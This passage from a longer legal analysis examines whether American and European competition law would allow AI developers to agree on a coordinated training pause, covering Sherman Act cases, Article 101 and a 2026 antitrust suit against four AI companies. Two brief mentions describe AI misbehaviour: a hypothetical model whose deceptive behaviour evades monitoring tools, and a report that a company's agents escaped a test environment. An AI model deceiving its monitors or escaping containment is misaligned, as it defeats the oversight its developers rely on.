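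Whether the order applied abroad would depend on how Congress wrote it. American courts presume that a statute covers only conduct inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). A law that banned large training runs without mentioning those abroad would probably leave Northgate free to train in a data center in the Gulf or in Europe. Congress could instead ban such runs anywhere in the world by any company under American control. Its Iran sanctions already work this way. Since 2012, an American parent company has been liable if a foreign subsidiary does business with Iran that would be illegal for the parent.

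The US government can also use export law to restrict work abroad. Sending model weights or training code to a foreign data center can count as an export, and the Commerce Department may require a license for it. The department used this kind of power in its June 2026 order against Anthropic. Many advanced chips also remain subject to American export rules after they leave the country. Northgate would therefore struggle to move its existing models and equipment abroad if the government objected.

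Stopping people from leaving is harder. Northgate's researchers could resign and join a foreign developer such as France's Mistral, taking much of what they know with them. The government can restrict some work by Americans abroad, as it has done since 2022 for advanced chipmaking in China, but it has little power over foreign researchers who go home.

The length of the halt would also matter. A company probably wouldn't build a foreign laboratory to avoid a six-month halt, because the halt would end before the laboratory was ready. But it could rent foreign computers much sooner and run them from its US offices. Amodei has asked Washington to stop Chinese companies from using data centers outside China in this way, and a domestic halt would need a similar rule for American companies.

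## Does competition law forbid developers to agree on a pause?

In the United States, competition law probably forbids the kind of pause that would work best, a contract between rivals with penalties for cheating. If two developers signed such a contract to stop training for six months, a court could find it illegal without considering whether it made anyone safer. Each developer can legally stop on its own, and the two can probably test each other's models and share accident reports. European law leaves more room for safety arguments, but it also bans agreements to limit technical development, and permission under US law would not protect the developers in Europe.

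No court has ruled on a pause in AI development, so lawyers have to reason from older cases, mainly ones about televised football, engineers' fees and car exhausts.

### Section 1 and its penalties

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Taken literally, that would outlaw ordinary business, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that the statute "cannot mean what it says", and courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

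American courts use two main tests to judge agreements between competitors. Some types of agreement, such as price fixing, harm competition so reliably that courts treat them as illegal per se and do not consider any justification for them. For other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025) says in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that most American antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason. The choice of test often decides the case, because in a per se case the government has little to prove beyond the agreement itself.

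The Justice Department can prosecute violations as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. It generally prosecutes only clear per se offenses. The department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties such as customers can also bring civil suits.

Private plaintiffs who win receive treble damages. If customers proved that a pause by Northgate and Calloway cost them $1 billion, the court would award them $3 billion plus legal fees. They could collect all of it from Northgate, which would have no right to make Calloway pay a share. Proving the loss would be hard, since nobody knows what an untrained model could have done or what it would have cost to use. But Felstead points out that a company's chief lawyer must decide whether to risk years of litigation, and that a friendly federal government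 could not stop the states from suing.

### Is a pause an output restriction?

Felstead defines an output restriction as an agreement among competitors to limit the production, development or availability of products. A halt on training limits development, and a halt on release limits availability.

The companies could reply that they would still be selling their existing models, and might even serve more customers by using the computers freed from training. This partly answers a claim that the pause created a shortage. But companies also compete to develop better products, and a customer who wanted a better model gains little from more access to the old one.

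The leading case on output limits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which organizes American college sports, limited how many football games its members could televise. Under its plan for 1982 to 1985, no college could appear on television more than six times in two years. The NCAA said it wanted to protect ticket sales. The Court found that the plan artificially limited the quantity of televised football, and that colleges would have shown many more games without it.

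The NCAA also enforced its plan much as developers might enforce a pause. When it first restricted broadcasts in 1951, the University of Pennsylvania announced that it would televise all its home games anyway. The NCAA declared it a member in bad standing, the four colleges due to play there that year refused to come, and Pennsylvania gave in. An AI agreement with an equally effective punishment would deter developers from breaking it, but it would also closely resemble the arrangement the Court struck down.

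Northgate and Calloway might also argue that a pause is temporary and changes only when they compete. The engineers in the 1978 case made a similar argument. Their rules prohibited discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer but allowed bargaining afterward, and they said this changed only the timing of competition. The Court disagreed, because a client bargaining with one engineer no longer has several competing for the job. That reasoning does not settle whether a pause is legal, because both companies would compete again afterward. A short pause would therefore do less harm than a permanent limit, but that helps the companies only if the court is willing to measure the harm.

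### Would a court condemn it per se?

In the football case, the Court said it would ordinarily hold a limit on output illegal per se. It made an exception because teams cannot play unless they agree on matters such as the size of the field. It therefore considered the NCAA's justifications under the rule of reason, but rejected them. AI companies would struggle to use this exception, since Northgate needs no agreement with Calloway to train or sell a model.

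The opinion is more useful to them where it accepts that colleges had to agree among themselves not to pay players, because a college that adopted the rule alone might soon lose its ability to compete. This closely resembles the argument for a coordinated pause. But the Court accepted the colleges' reasoning because the shared rules preserved a distinct product, amateur college football, that fans might not otherwise be able to watch. Northgate and Calloway would have to show that AI safe enough to trust is a similar product, and that only a joint pause could make it available. The passage has also lost much of its authority. In *NCAA v. Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) treated the earlier remarks about unpaid players as asides and upheld an order against some of the NCAA's limits on what players may receive.

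The novelty of AI may not help the companies much either. Felstead's 2025 paper cites the football case for the idea that courts may avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. But the U.S. Supreme Court said in that case that its decision was not based on inexperience. In a footnote, the Court accepted inexperience as a reason not to extend per se rules to new kinds of agreement, but added that limits on price and output are usually harmful enough to condemn in any industry. The companies would therefore have to persuade a court that a safety pause is a new kind of agreement, not just an old kind in a new industry.

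Cases about delayed medicines suggest that the legality of an AI pause is uncertain. In 2003, a federal appeals court held that it was illegal per se for a drug company to pay a rival to keep a cheaper version of the heart drug Cardizem CD off the market. In 2013, the Supreme Court chose the rule of reason for payments of this kind that settle patent disputes. An AI pause would involve no patent dispute, but the Supreme Court's ruling shows that courts do not automatically condemn every agreement to delay a product.

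The most promising way to reach the rule of reason is probably to make the pause part of a larger joint project. Courts have long allowed a restraint that serves a legitimate transaction. The 1978 opinion cites an English case from 1711, in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise applied only locally and for a limited time, and it made the business easier to sell. Similarly, Northgate and Calloway could set up a joint safety laboratory and agree not to train larger models until it reported. A court would ask whether the laboratory needed the pause. If its researchers could do the same work while training continued, the project would not justify the pause.

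### Can safety justify the agreement?

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be allowed to argue that the pause made people safer. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ethics code, which banned members from competing on price, by arguing that engineers who had to offer the lowest price would do inferior work and endanger the public. The trial judge did not decide whether this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that he did not need to. It called the defense a "frontal assault" on the principle behind the statute.

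The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so judges may ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, but not whether competition is good for the public. It also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, and exempting them all would leave the statute covering very little. An industry that thinks competition is too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption, as farmers' cooperatives and insurers have done.

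If a court applied this reasoning to a pause, evidence about the danger of AI might make no difference. Northgate could call leading scientists to testify that its next model might kill many people, and the judge could believe them and still rule against it. The usual argument for a coordinated pause would weaken the companies' defense further, because its premise is that competition itself causes the danger. The companies could instead argue that a disaster would harm competition by destroying the AI market. But in the football case, the appeals court rejected the claim that "competition will destroy the market" as inconsistent with the Sherman Act.

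Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins with a failed test, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. This distinction is weaker than it seems, since a bridge collapse also kills people who never hired the engineer. An AI disaster could be larger, but the 1978 opinion doesn't depend on scale. A judge convinced that millions of lives were at risk might still look hard for a way around the precedent.

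### Decisions that were kinder to safety rules

In a footnote in the engineers' case, the Court approves of some restrictions that protect people from unsafe products. It cites *Tripoli Co. v. Wella Corp.* (1970), in which an appeals court let a maker of professional hair products stop a wholesaler from selling them to the general public. Such a restriction must have no anticompetitive effect, and it must serve the seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. A pause might meet the second condition, but probably not the first. The cases also differ because Wella was restricting the sale of its own products, while Northgate would be restricting Calloway's.

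Courts also accept that competitors can usefully agree on safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognized that private standards can help competition when experts set them through a fair process. But in that case, makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited people to attend a meeting and vote against approving plastic conduit, and the Court let a verdict against one of them stand. The Court also distinguished agreeing on a standard from jointly enforcing it, which courts examine more strictly. In an earlier case, it had let a suit proceed against gas companies that allegedly refused to supply gas for burners that had not passed their association's tests. Northgate and Calloway could therefore face much less legal risk by agreeing on a test for dangerous capabilities than by agreeing to stop work when a model failed it.

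The decision most helpful to developers may be *United States v. Brown University* (1993). Leading universities had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it and to compare the offers they made to the same applicants. An appeals court ordered the trial judge to consider more fully the argument that this helped poorer students attend and gave applicants more choice. The case settled before the judge could do so. AI companies could likewise argue that a pause would give customers safer products to choose from, but they would lack the universities' charitable purpose.

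In the engineers' case, Justices Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist wanted to leave more room for professional rules that do some harm to competition. They still voted against the engineers because the ban was much too broad. The majority also objected that it covered both simple and complicated projects, and clients with and without experience. A pause that covered only models that had failed a specific test would be easier to defend than a six-month stop for everyone.

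Later decisions have not weakened the central rule. In 2021, all nine justices in *Alston* rejected the NCAA's argument that it deserved special treatment because it served important social goals. They repeated the 1978 advice that an industry seeking an exemption should go to Congress.

### The carmakers and pollution controls

The closest American case on delaying technology ended without a ruling. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the government had encouraged carmakers to develop pollution controls together, but was now accusing them of using that cooperation to delay the technology from as early as 1953.

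A grand jury had already investigated the companies for eighteen months without charging anyone. The companies then negotiated for eight months and accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, without admitting liability. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, recounts that several states and cities tried to block the settlement or add an admission of liability, because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped them win treble damages. The judge rejected their requests and approved the decree in October 1969.

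The surviving version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), banned the carmakers from agreeing to limit the development of pollution controls or to delay their installation. It allowed otherwise lawful joint research.

The decree shows that the Justice Department regarded an agreement to delay technology as a restraint of trade, but not that a court would have agreed. The government said the carmakers had held back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back one they considered dangerous. That difference might matter a great deal to a jury or a prosecutor, but under the 1978 precedent a judge should not ask whether the delayed technology is good for the public.

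The private suits that followed show how hard it can be to prove the effects of a delay. In a 1973 ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the court noted that the plaintiffs were not trying to prove any specific delay in developing the devices. Customers of AI companies would find the effects of a delay easier to prove if the companies had signed an agreement with start and end dates.

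### Why a stronger pause is easier to attack

Felstead's 2025 paper applies section 1 to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Voluntary pausing and a legal requirement raise little concern because neither depends on a promise among competitors, but the other two versions are riskier.

In a pausing agreement, the companies promise one another that they will curtail research, development and supply. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would hold this illegal per se. The shared auditor is easier to defend, because each company signs a separate contract with an independent body that applies objective tests. But Calloway still has to stop when Northgate's model fails a test, so one company's result limits another's output. A plaintiff could also argue that the separate contracts amount to a single agreement, since no company would sign unless it expected the others to.

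The features that help a pause succeed are also useful evidence for a plaintiff.

| Feature | How it helps the pause | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| A written promise to stop | Gives each company confidence in the others | It proves that an agreement exists |
| Notice of a failed test | Tells rivals when to stop | It links one company's output to another's, and may reveal when products will launch |
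| Verification | Exposes secret training | It shows the companies policing one another's output |
| Penalties | Make defection costly | They show that members were not free to compete |
| A joint decision to resume | Prevents an early restart | It looks like an agreement on launch dates |

Contractual penalties may also be unenforceable. In the original two-firm example, Northgate races unless the expected penalty is more than 1. A contract could set a penalty of 5, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise that would carry out an illegal restraint of trade. If Northgate broke the agreement, it could refuse to pay and argue that the agreement had been illegal from the start. The expected penalty might then be close to zero, and the companies would still run the legal risk of having made the agreement.

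The companies could reduce the risk by dropping the duty to stop when a rival's model fails. Each company would promise the auditor only to pause its own failed models, and the auditor would publish the results. A court would probably see this as closer to a safety standard. But Calloway could then keep working on a similar model while Northgate paused, which is what Northgate feared.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting another project that comes close to building AGI first, if that project shares its values and cares about safety. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead thinks a decision merely to stop competing would probably be lawful, since OpenAI could make it alone. Assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement that limits output,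 which competition law may forbid.

### The case that safety cooperation is already lawful

Competition law allows a lot of cooperation short of a pause. Felstead doubts that joint testing, sharing incident reports or building models together for safety research would raise serious antitrust concerns, and thinks most such projects would be lawful under the rule of reason. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead still worries that companies will avoid useful projects because the law is unclear.

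In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One believed the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, and another suggested that a safety standards body might be enough. Several distrusted exemptions on principle, and one recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition.

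These experts were asked about slowing down, so their answers bear directly on a pause. But calling cooperation "legitimate" or "narrow" doesn't settle whether its safety benefits can justify harm to competition. One of them argued that the engineers' case may prevent agencies and courts from weighing the two. If so, a shared test or a joint laboratory could still be lawful under the rule of reason, because it may improve products, but a pause whose only benefit is stopping dangerous work could not.

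The optimistic view is therefore persuasive about cooperation that leaves each company free to decide when to train and release its models. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma need an agreement that takes that freedom away, and the optimistic view is much less persuasive about agreements of that kind.

### Article 101 in Europe

The European Union's main rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the EU and may affect trade between its member countries. Its examples include agreements that limit production, technical development or investment, so an agreement to pause comes close to the treaty's wording.

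Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, explain that European law interprets "agreement" broadly. The term covers informal understandings between companies, even ones they never carry out. Some agreements restrict competition "by object", meaning they are harmful enough by nature that the authorities need not prove any actual effect. These include agreements to limit output, payments to delay a rival's product, and exchanges of information that make competitors' behavior more predictable. A notice that Northgate's model has failed and will launch late might count as such an exchange.

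Unlike the American per se rule, EU law in principle lets companies justify even a restriction by object. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. They rarely succeed in doing so for such restrictions.

First, the agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. A pause alone delays progress, at least in capabilities. Hua and Belfield note that companies are most likely to show a gain when they combine complementary skills, so a pause with joint safety research would again be more likely to meet this condition.

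Second, consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Hua and Belfield count improvements in safety as a benefit, and say they should outweigh harms to consumers such as higher prices or lower output. Suppose a pause costs European customers €10 billion, and an AI disaster would cost them €1 trillion. The pause is worth it to them if it makes a disaster at least one percentage point less likely. This is hard to prove, because companies have to show how likely and how large the benefit is, and nobody can measure a one-percentage-point change in the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

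The third condition is that the restriction must be indispensable, so the companies must explain why they could not have achieved the same benefit by acting alone. The prisoner's dilemma gives them a good argument, but an American court following the engineers' case might never consider that argument.

The last condition is that the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. A pause that covered all the leading developers would stop them from competing to build the next model, although they would still compete to sell existing ones. An agreement that left out some developers would be more likely to meet this condition but less likely to work.

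Another possible defense comes from *Wouters* (2002), in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed a Dutch bar association to restrict partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the association could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. This ruling looks more generous than the one in the American engineers' case, but in 2023, in a dispute over a breakaway football league, the Court held that the defense is not available for restrictions by object. So it would probably not help private companies that had agreed to limit their output.

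Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of AI cooperation and concluded that most of them, if carefully designed, should avoid serious problems under competition law. Their proposals include exchanging safety information and setting standards. A general agreement to stop training would be much harder to make legal.

### The 2021 car emissions case

In July 2021, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had broken Article 101 by limiting the development of cleaner diesel cars. The cars used AdBlue, a liquid that helps remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can use more of the liquid between refills and clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The companies coordinated the size of these tanks and the distance a car could travel before a refill, which reduced the pressure on each company to clean exhaust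 more thoroughly than the law required.

The Commission treated this as a restriction by object. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the companies therefore gained nothing by claiming they had not carried out the agreement. The final fines for BMW and Volkswagen came to €875 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* reports that the Commission cut the fines by 20% because it had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel. Companies that agree to pause AI development would probably not get the same discount, since the Commission has now set that precedent.

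The Commission also told the carmakers which forms of cooperation were acceptable. CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations* lists standardizing the shape of the AdBlue filler neck, discussing AdBlue quality and jointly developing dosing software. AI companies could similarly develop common tests or secure training environments, provided they did not use the meetings to agree on how far each would go.

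As in the American carmaker case, the companies had held back a technology that made their products cleaner, so we cannot infer from the decision how the Commission would respond to a sincere safety pause. The Commission can choose which cases to pursue, and might not want to punish companies for being careful. But private parties can sue in national courts regardless, and under Article 101(2) a prohibited agreement is automatically void, so a penalty clause would be no more dependable in Europe than in the United States.

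Daimler's escape from the fine also points to a problem with any secret pause. A company that wanted to leave the agreement could report it to the authorities and let its rivals pay the fines. A public agreement would avoid this temptation, because the authorities would already know about it.

### Why an American waiver would not be enough

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Even a broader waiver that covered a pause could change only American law. Hua and Belfield explain that EU competition law applies to foreign companies with activities or customers in Europe. All the leading American developers have European customers.

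Suppose Northgate and Calloway sign their agreement in California with Washington's permission, and their next models reach customers in France six months late. The European Commission could investigate, and the American waiver would be no defense because it permitted the agreement without requiring it. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. At Anthropic's recent run rate of $81 billion a year, the maximum would be about $8 billion, but its actual sales that year were lower. Britain has a similar law.

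Private claims can be even larger. Hua and Belfield mention a British case that sought £14 billion from Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers. That case later settled for £200 million, so a company may pay far less than a plaintiff demands.

The companies could not simply ask the European Commission for a matching waiver. Constantin reported that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbor for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability. Companies must now judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions of Article 101(3), and defend that judgment if challenged. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, and this would be worth seeking, although it does not bind the courts.

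The companies also could not easily leave Europe out of the pause. If they halted releases, they could exempt European customers, but they would then be offering 450 million people models they considered dangerous. If they halted training, they could not exempt anyone, because there would be no new model to sell.

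## Did the companies' public statements in September 2026 form an illegal agreement?

The public statements probably did not form an illegal agreement by themselves. The executives agreed that AI should advance more slowly, but none of them said by how much or promised to stop anything if the others did. Evidence about their companies' private meetings could show that they settled such terms there, and four customers have sued to obtain that evidence.

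### What the subscribers claim

The customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on September 18, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the country.

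Antitrust suits by customers usually allege that a price went up. These subscribers still pay the same price but say they are getting less for it, because a subscription includes the improvements that competition would have produced. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge" (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that would have been worth $3 a month more without the agreement. The loss is $36 a year, or $108 once damages are tripled, which is $108 million for a million subscribers.

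The plaintiffs also want an injunction against the alleged agreement. The injunction would probably not force any company to train faster, since each could still decide on its own to slow down.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to the companies settling the matter among themselves, but not to their asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

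As of October 3, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded and the court had not certified a class. Responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court had scheduled a first conference for December 23. Defendants in such cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint, so the first important ruling will probably be on whether the plaintiffs have described an agreement.

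### An essay as an offer

The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's September 12 essay as the offer, because it called for industry-wide coordination and limits on the rate of progress, and the endorsements by Musk, Altman and Hassabis later that day as acceptance. They say confirmation came on September 15, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

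They also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. That month, executives of the three companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Stan notes that the complaint contains no internal documents, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. Although the plaintiffs know that the companies talked, they apparently don't know what, if anything, the companies agreed to.

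The complaint also cites what Amodei and Altman said about an antitrust waiver. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies understood the legal risk, and that Altman's reply shows they went ahead anyway. Stan considers this sequence central to the case.

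A company may ask for permission because it has not yet made an agreement and wants to know whether it can, so a request is weaker evidence of an agreement than it may appear. Altman's full sentence also referred to beginning "the work of providing this confidence", and followed a remark welcoming consistent federal safety requirements. He may have meant outside testing and embedded evaluators, which OpenAI could arrange without its rivals. A civil plaintiff does not have to prove that the companies knew they were breaking the law, so evidence that they knew helps mainly by making an agreement seem more likely.

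If courts treated such requests for legal guidance as evidence of guilt, companies would have a reason to stop making them in public. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT-5.6, cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown might be illegal. OpenAI seems more likely to have asked out of caution than as part of a conspiracy.

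### What counts as an agreement

Companies can form an illegal agreement without signing a contract or meeting in secret. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court required evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". A public exchange of promises could meet that test.

A company does not form an agreement merely by watching a rival and responding. If a gas station raises its price and the one across the road copies it, both may earn more, but neither has promised anything. The Court confirmed in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) that this is not in itself unlawful. By the same reasoning, Calloway may lawfully see Northgate pause, conclude that it can now pause without falling behind, and do so, even if Northgate had hoped it would follow.

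Courts can find it hard to tell an agreement from a series of independent decisions, because the two can look the same from outside. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers accused the large regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. As evidence, they cited the companies' failure to enter neighboring markets and a remark by the head of Qwest, one of the companies, that competing there might make quick money "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company could have had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. A complaint needs enough facts to make an agreement plausible, not just conceivable.

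*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is more helpful to the plaintiffs. In 1934, the manager of a Texas theater chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He asked them to make competing theaters charge at least 25 cents for later showings of major films, and to keep those films out of double features. The distributors imposed these restrictions in several cities. The government had no direct evidence that the distributors had agreed with one another, but the Court found that they had. Each knew that the others had received the same proposal, and each risked losing business if it acted alone. The Court held that knowing "concerted action was contemplated and invited" and taking part was enough to establish an agreement.

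### Invitations that nobody accepts

Section 1 does not cover an invitation that every rival ignores. The FTC can still act, because the law it enforces also prohibits "unfair methods of competition", and the agency has applied that ban to public statements.

The FTC's 2006 case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, involved a conditional announcement. Valassis was losing money in a price war with its only competitor. On an investor call that Valassis knew the competitor would follow, its chief executive said the company would stop undercutting the competitor's prices to win its customers, but would resume the price war if the competitor kept going after Valassis's customers. The competitor did not take up the offer. Valassis settled with the FTC and accepted an order not to invite collusion again. In 2010, the FTC reached a similar settlement with U-Haul, whose chairman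 had told investors that the company would keep its prices up for a while to see whether its rival Budget would follow.

Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right about these statements. Customers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, so an ignored invitation usually leads to an order, not treble damages. State law can add some risk. In *Liu v. Amerco* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that a U-Haul customer could sue over the company's alleged invitation under a Massachusetts consumer protection law.

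An AI company has a better reason than Valassis to speak publicly. Its customers, employees and government need to know about a dangerous model, while nobody but a competitor had much use for Valassis's exact conditions for ending the price war. But that need justifies explaining the danger more easily than it justifies stating what rivals must do.

### Three announcements

Suppose first that Northgate announces a six-month pause because its monitoring tools keep missing deceptive behavior in its newest model. It says it will resume when the tools pass its own tests, and it has not discussed the decision with Calloway. This is the safest of the three announcements because Northgate would have the same reason to pause if Calloway did not exist, and its internal records would presumably show this. If Calloway stops a month later, the two pauses are parallel conduct. The announcement would be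 a little riskier if Northgate also said it hoped the whole industry would pause.

In the second case, Northgate announces that it will pause for six months if Calloway does. What this means legally depends on what happens next:

- If Calloway keeps training, there is no agreement, though the FTC could treat the announcement as an invitation to collude.
- If Calloway publicly accepts and both companies stop, a court would have little difficulty finding an agreement.
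- If Calloway says nothing but stops a week later, the court has to decide whether Calloway accepted the offer or made its own decision after learning something useful about a rival.

The last outcome is the hardest to judge. *Interstate Circuit* supports the plaintiffs, because Calloway knew about the proposal and then followed it. A case about airline baggage fees supports the companies. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held back mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, did not. About two weeks later, Delta announced a $15 fee starting December 5. A week after that, AirTran announced the same fee with the same start date. Passengers sued in 2009, and the judge refused to dismiss the case. The airlines won in 2017 because the evidence was as consistent with independent decisions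 as with a conspiracy, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2018.

A company in Northgate's position could therefore win and still spend most of a decade in court. It would also have trouble removing the risk through more careful wording, because the useful part of a conditional announcement also looks like an offer. In the assurance version of the two-firm example, Calloway stops once it is more than two-thirds sure that Northgate will stop, so an announcement that raises its confidence from 50% to 80% leads it to stop. Statements that reassure rivals raise suspicion under competition law because the same reassurance lets companies keep prices high.

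Anthropic came close to making such an announcement in June, and an article in Lawfare described the company as prepared to halt its most lucrative work if competitors verifiably did the same. But Anthropic named no rival, date or length of time. These omissions make its statement look less like an offer and less reassuring to a rival deciding whether to stop next month.

A company can reduce the risk by tying its pause to a fact its rivals do not control, such as an outside test result. It can also say it would support a law requiring everyone to stop. Calloway cannot learn from either statement what Northgate will do if Calloway stops voluntarily.

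In the third case, the chief executives of Northgate and Calloway speak on a private call, and the next morning both companies announce pauses from March 1 to September 1. This is by far the most dangerous case for the companies. AirTran could have copied the date from Delta's announcement in the baggage case, but Northgate and Calloway make their announcements simultaneously, so neither can have copied the other. The call gives them an opportunity to agree, and the matching dates suggest that they used it. They could still argue that they only discussed a security threat and then reacted to it in the same way, but they would need notes of the call to support this and a good explanation for why both chose to end their pauses on September 1.

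### Where the September statements fit

The events of September 12 most resemble the second case, with public replies to a public proposal, although Amodei did not say that Anthropic would stop if the others did. The alleged working group could bring them closer to the third case. The comparison with *Interstate Circuit* shows which parts of the plaintiffs' claim have supporting evidence.

| | Film distributors, 1934 | AI companies, 2026 |
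|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A letter naming all eight recipients | A public essay about the whole industry and the role of governments |
| Terms | A 25-cent minimum price and no double features | No speed, amount or starting date |
| Response | Distributors imposed the restrictions | Executives endorsed the direction, and Altman promised embedded evaluators |
| Risk of acting alone | Losing business to other distributors | Falling behind other developers |

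The last row gives the plaintiffs' best argument. Courts are more willing to infer an agreement when companies do something that would have hurt them if their rivals had not done it too. The companies' own executives had signed a statement saying that competition discouraged each of them from slowing alone, and Amodei had written that coordination would avoid sacrificing commercial advantage. If all four then slowed down, they would find it harder to claim that each had decided independently. The usual argument for a coordinated pause thus helps the plaintiffs, but they would still have to show that the companies slowed down.

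An earlier suit suggests that public statements can help such a case survive a motion to dismiss. Airline passengers accused American, Delta, Southwest and United of agreeing to limit the number of seats they offered. They relied partly on executives' repeated public praise for "capacity discipline". In 2016, a federal judge in Washington refused to dismiss the suit. Southwest and American later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. But the passengers could also point to years in which the airlines had limited capacity.

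The AI subscribers cannot yet point to anything similar. They acknowledge that development takes months, so an agreement made in September would not have affected products by the time they sued. They argue that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. The rapid releases that autumn do not support this argument, but they don't disprove an agreement, because much of the training for those models probably took place before September.

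The plaintiffs could try to add later events to their complaint, since both companies slowed down after their leaders had called for it. OpenAI paused training a week after the plaintiffs sued, and Anthropic announced in November that it would delay its next pretraining run. But OpenAI paused because its agents had escaped a test environment, which is a good reason to stop regardless of what Anthropic does. Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to a single event, though it came more than two months later and Google did not announce a matching delay. Under *Twombly*, a judge may ask whether such separate explanations are more plausible than an agreement.

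A more basic weakness is that the terms of the alleged agreement are missing. The federal appeals court that covers California has said that an antitrust complaint should state who did what, with whom, where and when. The subscribers can name the executives and give the date, almost to the hour, but they have much more trouble saying what the companies agreed to do. Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", which a company can believe and act on alone. The subscribers make a stronger claim, that the companies agreed progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce".

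An agreement does not have to specify a percentage, and companies could agree to slow down and settle the details later. But terms this vague would make it hard for any company to tell whether another had broken the agreement. Musk's reply was only three words long. Hetzscholdt notes that SpaceXAI also appears to have had less connection with the alleged working group than the other three companies, so the case against SpaceXAI is the weakest.

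Membership in a working group does not prove much either. In a 2015 case about guitar makers, the same appeals court held that attending trade meetings where companies exchange information and advocate strategies does not by itself suggest an illegal agreement. AI companies could meet every week to discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons and test methods without limiting anyone's training.

### Proving a loss

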